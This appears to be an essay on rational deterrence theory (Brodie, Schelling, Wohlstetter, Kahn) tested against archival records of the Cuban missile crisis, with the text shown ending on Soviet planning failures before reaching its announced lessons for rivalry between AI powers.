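# Rational deterrence theory and the archival record of nuclear crises, with its lessons for deterrence between AI powers

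## What deterrence theory assumed, 1946–1966

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by threatening harm that would outweigh its gain. States had long practised it when, after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, a small group of American scholars began to turn it into a theory. Several of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. The models that came out of their work are known as rational deterrence theory. They explain deterrence by assuming that states choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) call Bernard Brodie the theory's father and count Herman Kahn, Thomas Schelling, Glenn Snyder and Albert Wohlstetter among those who developed it. Officials in Washington,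 and later in Moscow, used it to guide policy.

These men wrote most of their best-known work before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when they had little to work from besides logic, engineering data and two world wars. Since the mid-1980s, governments and former officials have released records of that crisis, of several false missile warnings between 1979 and 1995, and of Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that may have alarmed Moscow. Historians can now compare the theory with what leaders, officers and warning systems did. The comparison is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because since 2025 some writers on AI have proposed that rival states keep their competition stable by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects.

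### Retaliation

*Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946) made the founding argument of deterrence theory. The American military establishment had so far existed to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors, made for surprise and terror. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. A state that expects to lose its own cities gains little by destroying its rival's a few hours or days earlier, and even if it won, it would suffer far more physical destruction than Germany had just suffered in defeat. A good chance of retaliation, or merely the belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an attack.

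Brodie thought war was still possible after the bomb. Modern war was already horrible enough that it should have deterred the dictators of the 1930s, but it had not. He expected that reckless or desperate men might come to power again, and hoped at least to convince the generals around them that aggression would bring heavy losses. His article *The Anatomy of Deterrence* (1959) made a similarly modest claim, that a large chance of ruin is enough to make a total war not worth any possible gain, even if ruin is not certain.

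By the late 1950s many commentators thought this balance was automatic. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, pointed out that the ten bombers would first have to survive an attack. Even if they were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand a bomb anywhere outside its crater, he put each bomber's chances at about one in a million. Survival was also only one of six requirements, and an attacker could study them all and exploit the one the force was least able to meet. A retaliatory force must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

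Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Later writers used the term mutual assured destruction (MAD) for a situation in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.

Schelling, an economist, drew the odd conclusion from this that two large arsenals can be safer than two small ones. In Schelling (1980), the reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, he supposes that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the country owns 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200 to leave fewer than 100. If it owns 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. Schelling conceded that this calculation was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races.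 By the same reasoning, Americans should welcome Soviet missile submarines that nobody can find, since a government confident of its second strike has no need to hurry. He compared the arrangement to the old custom of exchanging hostages between parties who do not trust each other.

Snyder and Kahn extended the theory beyond the all-out surprise attack. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Snyder combined two subjects that strategists had treated separately, deterring an attack and defeating one. He distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt an attacker afterwards, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the attacker that the attack will fail. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, discusses this distinction alongside the stability–instability paradox, in which smaller wars may look safer to start if both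 sides trust the nuclear balance to hold. Kahn, a RAND physicist, sorted threats by their purpose in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He treated preventing an attack on the United States itself as a different and easier task than preventing an invasion of its allies. When *Air Force Magazine* printed an extract from Kahn, its editors explained that deterrence had become "a two-way street".

### The fear of being second

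A force that can destroy its rival but cannot survive an attack endangers both sides. Wohlstetter compared this to a gun duel in the old West, where only the man who shoots first has much chance of surviving. Crisis stability is the opposite condition, in which neither side gains by striking first even when it fears war. Without it, a frightened government has a motive for pre-emption, which means striking because an enemy attack seems imminent.

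Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear alone could push two rational players into a war that neither wanted. He gave the example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In his book's version of the model, each side gets 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for being surprised, and 0 for a simultaneous attack. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it should not, through madness, mistake or accident.

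If that probability is 0.2 on each side, peace has an expected value of 0.64 and attack 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 0.8, peace is worth 0.04 and attack 0.1, so both attack. The players switch from peace to attack when the probability passes 0.5. Schelling had expected suspicion to reinforce itself, but in this model it does not. Either the underlying danger is already great enough to justify an attack, or the players see that it is not and stay calm.

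The spiral did appear when he added a warning system. Radar operators can mistake an attacking bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and set off a war. With a fixed budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that grows more afraid of attack will rationally accept a higher risk of false alarm. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then does the same, so war can become more likely even though both governments are careful and neither has decided on it.

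### Chicken

Theorists modeled crisis bargaining with a simpler game, Chicken, named after a contest in which two teenagers drive at each other and the first to swerve loses face. Zagare and Kilgour give the standard version, in which each state ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with state A's ranking written first.

| | B holds back | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 (status quo) | 2, 4 (B wins) |
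| A presses | 4, 2 (A wins) | 1, 1 (nuclear war) |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because if B holds back, A gets 4 by pressing and only 3 by holding back, and the same is true for B. Mutual pressing is not one either, because each side would get 2 by giving way and only 1 by continuing to press. Leaving aside strategies in which the players choose at random, the only equilibria are the two in which one side presses and the other gives way.

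The status quo that deterrence is supposed to preserve is not an equilibrium in the game theorists most often used to describe deterrence, which is awkward for a theory of peace. Deliberate nuclear war cannot happen between rational players in that game either, but only because the assumed ranking of outcomes rules it out. Later modellers, including Zagare and Kilgour, built other games to avoid this problem.

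It also makes threats hard to believe. If B has already pressed, A gets 1 by carrying out its threat and 2 by letting the matter go. Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND analyst, argued in a March 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), that a threat is inherently somewhat implausible if carrying it out would hurt the side that made it. To handle this problem, he asked how much risk each side would bear. If we treat the rankings in the table as real values, and A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will press, holding back is worth 2.6 to A and pressing 2.8. At 50% the two are equal. This break-even point is A's critical risk, above which A should hold back.

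Much of the theorists' advice to statesmen follows from this calculation. A state wins by convincing its rival that it is very likely to press, or by making defeat easier for the rival to accept. In 1965 Kahn gave the notorious example of a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Few governments would commit themselves as completely as a driver who throws away the steering wheel, and Schelling had already suggested something less absolute. A leader's threat to choose national suicide is not believable, but a leader can believably do things that could end in a war nobody chose. The final decision is then "not altogether under the threatener's control", because it depends on accident, false alarm, panic, mechanical failure, or one side's misreading of the other. Brinkmanship means deliberately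 raising this shared risk to press a rival. Schelling thought the brink was like a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where no one can say exactly how great the risk of falling is, rather than the usual picture of a cliff edge where one can stand and look down.

The idea of a threat that leaves something to chance mattered most for compellence, which means using a threat to make a rival do something or undo what it has done. Deterrence can be passive. If I park my car across your road, you decide whether to collide. To make you move a car that is already there, I have to start something that will hurt us both until you move it. Nobody will believe a man in a rowing boat who says, "Row, or I'll drown us both," but if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other may well pick up the oars. Schelling's pure case was a box containing a roulette wheel that spins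 once a day, with a small, known chance each time of starting a total war, and that nobody can switch off until the rival complies.

A worked example shows how much depends on the size of the risk. Say that a leader values winning a crisis at +10, backing down at −10 and nuclear war at −1,000. If she stands firm, either her rival yields or there is war, and the probability of war is p. Standing firm is then worth

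10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 10 − 1,010p.

Backing down is worth −10 for certain. Standing firm is better only if 10 − 1,010p is greater than −10, which means p must be below 20/1,010, or about 2%.

Suppose she puts the risk of war at 1%. Standing firm then has an expected value of −0.1, much better than the −10 for giving in, so she stands firm. If the true risk is 5%, the expected value is actually 9.5 − 50 = −40.5, about four times as bad as giving in. Her reasoning is sound, but her estimate of the risk is four percentage points too low. Making war more terrible lowers the risk worth running (if war is valued at −10,000, the limit is about 0.2%), but she must also judge the risk more precisely.

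One of Schelling's examples of a moderate threat was a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, the same 5%. With these values, a rival who sees a 5% risk will give way, which is why the tactic can work, but a rival who sees a 1% risk will not. Experience does not correct this underestimate. Schelling noted that a government that provokes a crisis and gets away with it has learned little about the danger, just as a person who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think it safe.

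### Five assumptions

No classical author set out the premises of the theory in one place. In their simplest form the models need five:

1. Unified choice: each state chooses as one actor.
2. Known stakes and forces: each state knows roughly what the other has and wants.
3. Control of forces: forces do only what leaders order.
4. Reliable warning: leaders can tell an attack from a false alarm.
5. Signals read as sent: a threat, a concession or an alert means to the receiver what the sender meant by it.

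The theorists knew that these assumptions were simplifications, and critics are wrong to say they ignored accidents. Schelling went furthest in relaxing the assumption that leaders control their forces, since his account of brinkmanship makes the loss of control a source of bargaining power. Wohlstetter also relaxed this assumption but saw the loss of control only as a danger. He warned that the dispersal, mobility and alertness that protect bombers from a planned attack also raise the chance that a broken part or a disturbed individual low in the chain of command will start an unplanned war.

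Wohlstetter and Schelling both doubted that warning would be reliable. Wohlstetter praised the "fail-safe" rule, under which bombers launched on an ambiguous warning turn back unless they receive a definite order to continue. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* listed false alarms among the real dangers and recommended forces that could survive an attack, so that no one would have to act on the first report.

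Schelling acknowledged the limits of assuming unified choice. He wrote that even an orderly government with cool-headed leaders is an imperfect decision system, whose choice in a crisis may depend on who is in the room or which studies happen to be finished. His matrices included little of this and normally treated each state as a single player. Ellsberg relaxed the requirement that each side know the stakes and forces, relying instead on its estimates of the other's values and likely choice. But those estimates still have to be roughly right, as the leader with her 1% estimate found.

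Theorists paid the least attention to the assumption that rivals read each other's signals correctly. Wohlstetter mentioned that governments can misjudge ambiguous signals, and Schelling that they can misjudge each other's commitments, but brinkmanship depends on correct reading more than any other part of the theory does. Schelling defined brinkmanship as creating a *recognizable* risk. The rival has to see an alert or a troop movement as pressure that he can end by yielding. If he takes it for preparation to attack, he has a reason to strike first.

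The classical theorists had identified many of the things that could go wrong, but they had hardly any evidence of how often they would, and their calculations depended on that frequency. A 2% threshold leaves a comfortable margin if the true risk in a crisis is one in ten thousand, but a risk of one in twenty would exceed it.

Brodie's claim that fear of nuclear war restrains leaders is more modest than the models others built on it. It requires only that leaders see a fair chance of ruin and want to avoid it, not that they have a payoff matrix, a precise estimate of risk or a perfectly informed rival. The models were meant to show which side will yield, how much risk is worth running, which forces make a crisis safe and how to win. Evidence that leaders were badly informed or misread each other would damage the models but could leave Brodie's claim standing. Evidence that leaders were frightened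 and careful would support his claim without showing that anyone can manage nuclear risk precisely. Leaders' fear protects against war only to the extent that leaders make the decision, so control of forces and reliable warning matter even to Brodie's claim.

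## The Cuban crisis as evidence before the archives opened, 1962–1990

On 14 October 1962 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, denied on television that the Soviet Union had offensive missiles in Cuba. The Wilson Quarterly's *Cuban Missile Crisis Legacies and Lessons* recounts that an American U-2 spy plane was photographing them at the time. CIA analysts identified the sites the next day, and on 16 October Kennedy formed a group of advisers, the Executive Committee (ExCom), to work out a response. On 22 October he announced the discovery and a naval blockade of the island, and Soviet ships turned back rather than test it. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested in a letter that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In a second letter on 27 October, he also asked for the removal of American missiles from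 Turkey. The same day, a Soviet air-defence crew in Cuba shot down a U-2. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for Kennedy's public promise not to invade.

### A textbook case

Most American writers of the 1960s counted the crisis as a success for the new strategic theory, and in particular for compellence, since Kennedy had to make Khrushchev undo something he had already done. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and a member of ExCom, gave the best-known version in his memoir *Thirteen Days*, in which a careful president turns down an air strike, picks the blockade and leaves his rival time to retreat. Ellsberg, in a draft called *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), quotes a writer who described this history as "the textbook to the graduated response" and thought it explained why Washington expected gradual pressure to work on North Vietnam too. The memoir came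 out in 1969, four years after the bombing of North Vietnam began, but officials had already drawn the same lesson. Bundy and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had both sat in ExCom, and Ellsberg notes that both ardently advocated the graduated bombing.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling called the crisis a contest in risk taking, in which Khrushchev gave way first. Albert Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, a historian of Pearl Harbor, put more weight on control. In *Controlling the risks in Cuba* (1965), they argued that leaders who face such stakes can divide their moves into small steps and so keep the power to choose at each one.

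The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If Khrushchev withdrew the missiles because of the risk of war, the crisis must have been dangerous for Kennedy as well. But if Kennedy could safely stop at every step, Khrushchev had less reason to fear an accident, and he must have withdrawn mainly because of American military superiority.

Kennedy put the chance of disaster at "between 1 out of 3 and even", according to Allison (1969), *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, which estimates that the worst outcome would have killed 100 million Americans, over 100 million Russians and millions of Europeans. Those odds do not fit the theory of brinkmanship. The leader in the earlier worked example should give way once the risk of war passes about 2%. She should stand firm at a risk of one in three only if nuclear war would be at most five times as bad as a diplomatic defeat. Kennedy may have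 been speaking loosely after the event, may have expected to be able to retreat at a later step, or may not have been weighing costs in this way. Nobody could tell which from what the participants had published by 1969.

### Three explanations of one blockade

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, thought that nearly everyone who wrote about the crisis, the Wohlstetters included, was using the same method without noticing it. They treated a government as a single person, looked at what it had done, and worked out which goal the action would have served. This is the rational actor model. In a longer version of the paper that RAND circulated, Allison (1968) gives the example of Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two RAND specialists who went through Khrushchev's possible motives. They rejected the idea that he was only probing American intentions, because he was also installing intermediate-range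 missiles, which cost more and were easier to spot.

The method explains the blockade well. In Allison's account, ExCom weighed six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike and a blockade. Doing nothing would have left the missiles in place, and diplomacy would have given Soviet crews time to finish them. Castro did not control the missiles. An invasion would have set American troops against some 20,000 Soviet ones. The Air Force could not guarantee that a strike would destroy every missile. A strike large enough to remove the means of retaliation would have taken at least 500 sorties, killed Russians and invited an attack on Berlin or Turkey. The blockade was firm without being violent, it took place where the US Navy was strongest, and it left the next choice to Khrushchev.

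Allison then explained the same decision with an organisational process model, in which a government is a loose alliance of organisations that follow their own routines. Leaders can choose only among things that their organisations already know how to do. On this view, the blockade won partly because the air strike that the Air Force offered ExCom was so large and uncertain. Allison took a clearer example from Roberta Wohlstetter's research on Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 the commander of the Pacific Fleet had a war warning and reports that Japanese embassies had orders to destroy their code machines. A single rational commander would have moved the ships out of harbour and sent up air patrols, but the Navy followed the same routine as the day before.

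In Allison's bureaucratic politics model, a decision results from bargaining among officials with different jobs and ambitions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an air strike, while McNamara soon came to favor a blockade. Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow in September against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and he faced congressional elections in November, so he could hardly do nothing. Most of these men could accept a blockade, whether or not it was the best answer to the strategic problem.

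Allison compared the student of foreign policy to someone who watches a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. The viewer will assume that a single player is trying to win. After several games, the viewer may suspect that separate organisations are moving the pieces by rote, or that several players are bargaining over each move.

The models also lead to different explanations of why Soviet crews left the missile sites in Cuba uncamouflaged after Moscow had taken such care to ship the weapons secretly, a puzzle Allison took up in *Essence of Decision* (1971). An analyst who assumes a rational actor has to suppose that Khrushchev wanted the Americans to find the sites, or that he cared more about speed. The explanation from organisational routine is more convincing. The crews built the sites as they always had at home, where they had no need to hide them. An analyst of bureaucratic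 politics would look for a quarrel in Moscow between officials who wanted speed and officials who wanted secrecy, but in 1971 had no Soviet documents to search for evidence of one.

The general weakness of Allison's evidence was that he relied heavily on memoirs by men who had worked for Kennedy for the American side, and on inference for the Soviet side. His models also had problems. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) credited him with an enormous influence on the teaching of foreign policy, but found that few scholars had checked the models' internal logic and concluded that all three needed substantial reformulation. Still, Allison had picked a hard test for his own argument, because, as he said, the rational actor model ought to work best for a crisis decision made by a few men in one room. If routines and bargaining mattered even there, the assumptions of unified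 choice and control of forces were both doubtful.

### The case-study critics

In the 1970s other political scientists began to compare the theory with a range of crises. Alexander George and Richard Smoke's *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974) examined eleven American attempts at deterrence, from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to Cuba. They found that governments rarely challenge a commitment directly and instead look for a way around it that seems to carry limited risk. They also proposed that a challenger nearly always believes he can calculate and control the risks. This is a problem for brinkmanship, which works only if the rival doubts that he can control them.

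Robert Jervis's 1979 article *Deterrence Theory Revisited* sorted the literature into three waves. The first was the work of Brodie and his contemporaries just after 1945. The second came from the theorists of the late 1950s and is what most people mean by deterrence theory. Jervis placed George and Smoke in the third, which was at last checking the theory against evidence.

In *Between Peace and War* (1981), Richard Ned Lebow studied 26 crises and found that leaders often challenged commitments their rivals fully intended to defend. Trouble at home or fear of decline convinced these leaders that they had to act, and they then persuaded themselves that the other side would give in. Earlier critics had blamed failures on bad execution or on using deterrence where it did not belong. Lebow came to think that deterrence is "by its very nature a seriously flawed strategy", because threats add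 to the fear and pressure that drive such leaders to act.

Lebow and Stein (1990) point out in *Deterrence* that one of Moscow's aims was to deter an American invasion of Cuba, so from the Soviet side the missiles were themselves a deterrent. American writers had taken it for granted that Kennedy was defending the status quo and Khrushchev was challenging it. When two governments each believe they are the defender, both will read resistance as aggression, and the assumption that signals are understood as the sender meant them fails.

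### The symposium of 1989

Defenders of the theory replied in January 1989, when *World Politics* printed a set of articles on the subject. In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal (1989) accepted that case studies are essential for suggesting ideas, but found them "so biased as to be useless" as tests of deterrence. The critics had looked mostly at crises, which usually occur after somebody has decided to challenge a commitment, so their cases tended to leave out the times when deterrence had worked.

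Achen and Snidal also doubted that scholars could agree on what happened in the crises. One study called the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island near the Chinese coast that Taiwan held, a success for deterrence. George and Smoke called it a failure, and Lebow left it out as not acute enough. Achen and Snidal did not trust leaders' own explanations either. Rational deterrence theory, they argued, requires only that leaders behave as if they had weighed costs and benefits. The two disagreed about whether statesmen often make such calculations. They reconstructed Kennedy's thinking along rational lines but warned readers not to take this as support for the theory, because they had written it to show how easily anyone can produce such a reconstruction.

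This argument is strong on inference but weaker as a defence of the theory. Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, mention Egypt's war minister, who estimated in May 1967 that his forces could handle the US Sixth Fleet if it came to Israel's aid. They ask whether Achen and Snidal would treat this as madness, which falls outside the theory, or as a gross miscalculation, which the theory has to face. If theorists can exclude every such case, no evidence can count against the theory. Lebow and Stein list four things that deterrence theorists generally assume about would-be challengers: that they choose means to fit their ends, that they gamble for gain, that they are free of domestic constraints, and that they know whether they are challenging or defending. On their reading, the cases contradict these assumptions, and the theories describe "nonexistent decision makers operating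 in nonexistent environments".

Jervis, in *Rational Deterrence*, took a position between the two. He argued that many findings that contradict the theorists of the late 1950s fit some broader version of rational choice, but that others do not, because policies are often poor and behaviour inconsistent. More usefully, he pointed out that a rational model takes a leader's values and beliefs as given, and only research on real leaders can supply them. He also rejected the comparison of decision makers to athletes who play well without knowing any physics, which Achen and Snidal had borrowed from the economist Milton Friedman. Athletes practise constantly and see at once whether a shot went in, whereas statesmen face few crises, all of them different, and seldom get clear feedback.

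George and Smoke (1989), in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, complained that a theory as abstract as Achen and Snidal's could not predict the outcome of any particular case. They said it overlooked the challenger's choice among several kinds of challenge, and that a defender may do better by offering something as well as threatening. Deterrence can also fail in different ways, so they thought it a mistake to look for one cause of failure. They pointed out that Achen and Snidal had themselves conceded that analysts were still struggling to write down a satisfactory version of the deterrence game.

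### Thirty-four successes or two

The obvious way to correct for a small, biased set of cases is to study many more. Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work*, collected 54 episodes between 1900 and 1980 in which an outside power threatened to fight to protect a third country from attack. Deterrence worked more often if the defender had close economic and political ties to that country and the stronger forces nearby. Whether the defender had nuclear weapons made no systematic difference. This is weak evidence about direct attacks on nuclear powers, which the study did not cover, and its cases begin 45 years before nuclear weapons existed.

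Huth and Russett later revised the set to 58 cases and counted 34 successes, almost 60%. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same material and accepted only ten cases as real attempts at deterrence, of which at most two had succeeded. Both teams used essentially the same definition, but they differed over how to tell whether a government had seriously meant to attack. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein replied that governments move troops for all sorts of reasons, and they wanted documents and the judgement of historians. For example, they found no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning to attack Turkey in 1947, so they concluded that the United States had not deterred an attack.

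Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, answered that the documents for many of these crises were not available. Historians who know how a crisis ended may also read intentions back into it, and Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules to prevent this. Both complaints are fair, because counting troops will classify some bluffs as successes, and requiring written proof of intent will exclude real successes if a leader dropped the idea before anyone wrote it down.

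Huth and Russett left the Cuban crisis out of their data because they were counting attempts to prevent an armed attack, and Kennedy had been trying to prevent a deployment. The crisis would also have been hard to score, because Khrushchev removed the missiles but got a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and, as Americans learned much later, a secret assurance about the missiles in Turkey.

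### The crises that never happened

Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argued that both teams had misunderstood their own cases because of a selection effect. The crises we can study are not a random sample of all the threats that governments make. Suppose the great powers have made 100 commitments to defend others, 80 strong and 20 weak, and rivals challenge 4 of the strong ones and 16 of the weak ones. A historian who studies the 20 crises will see a weak commitment in 16 of them and may well conclude that deterrence works poorly. But those crises leave out the 76 strong commitments that were never challenged. Rivals challenged 5% of the strong commitments and 80% of the weak ones, so strength deterred many challenges that would otherwise have become crises.

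Fearon goes further by separating general deterrence, which stops a rival from challenging, from immediate deterrence, in which the defender answers a challenge with a threat. Challenging a strong commitment is risky, so only a rival who wants the prize badly will try it, and he has already allowed for the defender's resistance. A rival who challenges a weak commitment is more often an opportunist, who will back down if he meets any resistance. Suppose that the defender's threat turns back 1 of the 4 determined challengers and 12 of the 16 opportunists.

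| | Strong commitments | Weak commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 | 20 |
| Never challenged | 76 | 4 |
| Challenged | 4 | 16 |
| Challenger backs down | 1 | 12 |
| Commitment holds in the end | 77 (96%) | 16 (80%) |

In the crises alone, threats succeeded in 25% of the strong cases and 75% of the weak ones, the reverse of what one would expect from the theory. Yet strong commitments held more often overall. Threats succeeded in 13 of the 20 crises, or 65%. A researcher who discards every crisis in which the threats look like bluff is left with 4 cases and 1 success. Fearon thinks Lebow and Stein did much the same to Huth and Russett's data by insisting on serious intentions, which kept the crises in which deterrence was least likely to work.

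He illustrates this with two German decisions. In 1903, during a dispute over Venezuela's debts, German diplomats expected no American resistance. Theodore Roosevelt's naval build-up in the Caribbean then persuaded them to accept arbitration, although historians still dispute whether he would have fought. In July 1914 the German chancellor thought there was about an even chance that Russia would fight for Serbia, but he backed Austria anyway. Russia's mobilisation was far more believable than Roosevelt's warships, but it did not stop the war.

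Fearon had also tested the idea on Huth and Russett's 58 cases in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994). Defenders that were allied with the threatened country or near it were more likely to fight, but their threats were also more likely to fail, as his argument predicts. Defenders with closer trade ties were also more likely to fight, but their threats worked more often, which does not fit his argument. The evidence therefore favors his argument but is not conclusive. Signorino and Tarar later argued in *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence* (2006) that ordinary statistical models are biased if they ignore how each side anticipates the other.

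Selection effects are only a partial defense of the theory. Some of the 76 strong commitments that nobody challenged may have protected countries that nobody wanted to attack, and those cases are not evidence that deterrence worked. Counting crises or quiet years cannot show how often deterrence works. A close study of one crisis, such as Cuba, can show how leaders make decisions once deterrence has partly failed, how much they know, and whether their forces obey orders.

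### What the files were supposed to show

By 1990 former Soviet officials had begun to talk about Cuba, and the US government had begun to release its records. The two sides of the debate expected very different things from this evidence. Lebow and Stein, who expected the most, recommended tracing decisions through it step by step. They thought it would show frightened leaders acting to avoid losses and explaining away warnings, and in 1989 they were already citing early Soviet accounts of Khrushchev's motives. Allison's argument implied that the records would be full of routines and office politics, with the president choosing from a few options that others had drafted.

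Achen and Snidal expected little from the archives because they thought leaders' reports of their own thinking were very noisy data, which scholars should discount far more than common sense would suggest. If Khrushchev remembered being terrified, that was interesting, but the evidence that counted was his withdrawal of the missiles. Huth and Russett were more willing to use documents, provided that scholars fixed the rules for reading them in advance. Jervis thought even a believer in rational choice needed the files, because without them nobody could say what Kennedy or Khrushchev wanted or how large they thought the risk was.

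Nearly all of this debate concerned what leaders were thinking. Schelling and Wohlstetter had worried just as much about mistaken warnings and loss of control over weapons, but the published accounts of the crisis contained little about either. To learn more, researchers would have to look below the level of ExCom, in the logs of ships, air bases and radar stations.

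## What Kennedy and Khrushchev knew and decided

Kennedy secretly recorded the ExCom meetings, and the Soviet leadership kept notes. Governments and former officials released this material in stages over some forty years. At first historians had only American minutes and cables to compare with the memoirs. Bernstein used these sources in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1980) to conclude that on 27 October Kennedy privately made a hedged promise to remove the American Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

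The recordings show how much Kennedy wanted to trade the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. With the Joint Chiefs urging an invasion, he told his advisers that he could hardly invade Cuba, with so much bloodshed, when a deal over Turkey would have removed the missiles. Bundy transcribed the tapes of 27 October in the 1980s, and the psychologist James Blight edited them as *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*. The Kennedy Library opened 17 hours of tape in 1996. Much less survives of the generals' discussions, because the Joint Chiefs ordered their tapes destroyed in 1974.

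From March 1987 Blight and his colleagues also brought former officials together to argue over the newly opened papers. At the first meeting, in Florida, Bundy read out a letter from Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state. Rusk wrote that on the evening of 27 October Kennedy had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose a public trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, so that he could accept it without seeming to yield. Khrushchev settled before the plan was used, and some editors of the tapes doubt the story. In Moscow in January 1989 Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that when he edited *Thirteen Days* he had cut a "very explicit" reference to the Jupiters from Robert Kennedy's diary. The National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, has collected the rival accounts. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* recounts how Soviet veterans also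 revealed at these conferences that their forces in Cuba had had tactical nuclear weapons.

Soviet documents became available more slowly. Garthoff, in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1988), still called Khrushchev's memoir, dictated from memory, the best and almost the only source on the decision to send the missiles. In 1997 Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali published *"One Hell of a Gamble"*, based partly on notes of the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Blanton, in *Annals of Blinksmanship* (1997), praised the book but complained that few other scholars could see the files and that Fursenko and Naftali hardly explained the terms of their access. The Presidium notes have since been published in Russian and English, so other scholars can check the parts of the book that rely on them.

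In May 2022 the Russian defence ministry declassified more than 30 further documents on the operation in Cuba. They reveal much about how badly Khrushchev's officers planned it, but little new about his motives.

### The decision to send the missiles

Khrushchev put his plan to the Presidium on 21 May 1962. He wanted a defence treaty with Castro and nuclear missiles in Cuba under Soviet command. Vladimir Malin's terse notes of the meeting, translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), record the plan under the question of how to help Cuba "remain firm". They include the instruction "Carry this out secretly. Then declare it." Khrushchev called this "an offensive policy".

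The order of those two steps makes sense in Schelling's terms. If Khrushchev had announced the missiles in advance, Kennedy could have tried to deter him from sending them. Once they were in Cuba, Kennedy would have to compel him to remove them, which is much harder. But the plan would work only if the missiles stayed secret until they were in place.

Khrushchev's motives are less clear than his method. On the night of 22 October, waiting for Kennedy's speech, he told the Presidium that he had not wanted a war, only to "intimidate and restrain the USA vis-à-vis Cuba", according to notes of the session in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. He was speaking privately to colleagues, so this was not propaganda, but his plan was failing and he had reason to recall its most defensible purpose. *Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) argues that he was moved by resentment of American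 assertiveness in Europe as well as by fear that Kennedy would invade Cuba and humiliate Moscow. The fear had some basis. The United States had backed a failed invasion in 1961 and then run a covert campaign to overthrow Castro. After reading the files on that campaign, McNamara said that in Cuba's place he might have expected an invasion too.

Anastas Mikoyan, a senior member of the Presidium, warned Khrushchev that the Americans would find the launchers and bomb them, probably killing Soviet soldiers. HistoryNet reports that Khrushchev finally told him, "Let's not talk about it anymore." On 24 May every member present signed the plan, according to a note in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Sergei Biryuzov, the commander of the strategic missile forces, then visited Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert. On his return, he told Khrushchev that the island's palm trees would hide the missiles.

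General Igor Statsenko, whose division had to install the missiles in Cuba, flew over the sites in July and saw at once that the palm trees would not hide them. His *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (1962, Wilson Center Digital Archive) describes about 50 palms per hectare, 12 to 15 metres apart, with crowns covering roughly a sixteenth of the ground. Radchenko and Zubok found that the officers reported this to their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

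Statsenko's other complaints are just as basic. His men had to survey 151 areas on foot to find ten launch sites, because the sites chosen in Moscow were too rugged and too bare. Cuban power stations ran at a frequency that Soviet equipment could not use. The planners had forgotten the autumn rains. The men could not live in dugouts in that climate, so they put up tent cities, which made them easy to spot from the air. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* reports that until August Moscow ignored requests for equipment that could withstand the heat and damp. Statsenko was writing for his superiors and had a reputation to protect, but many of these faults were measurable, and he also reported drunkenness and indiscipline among his own men.

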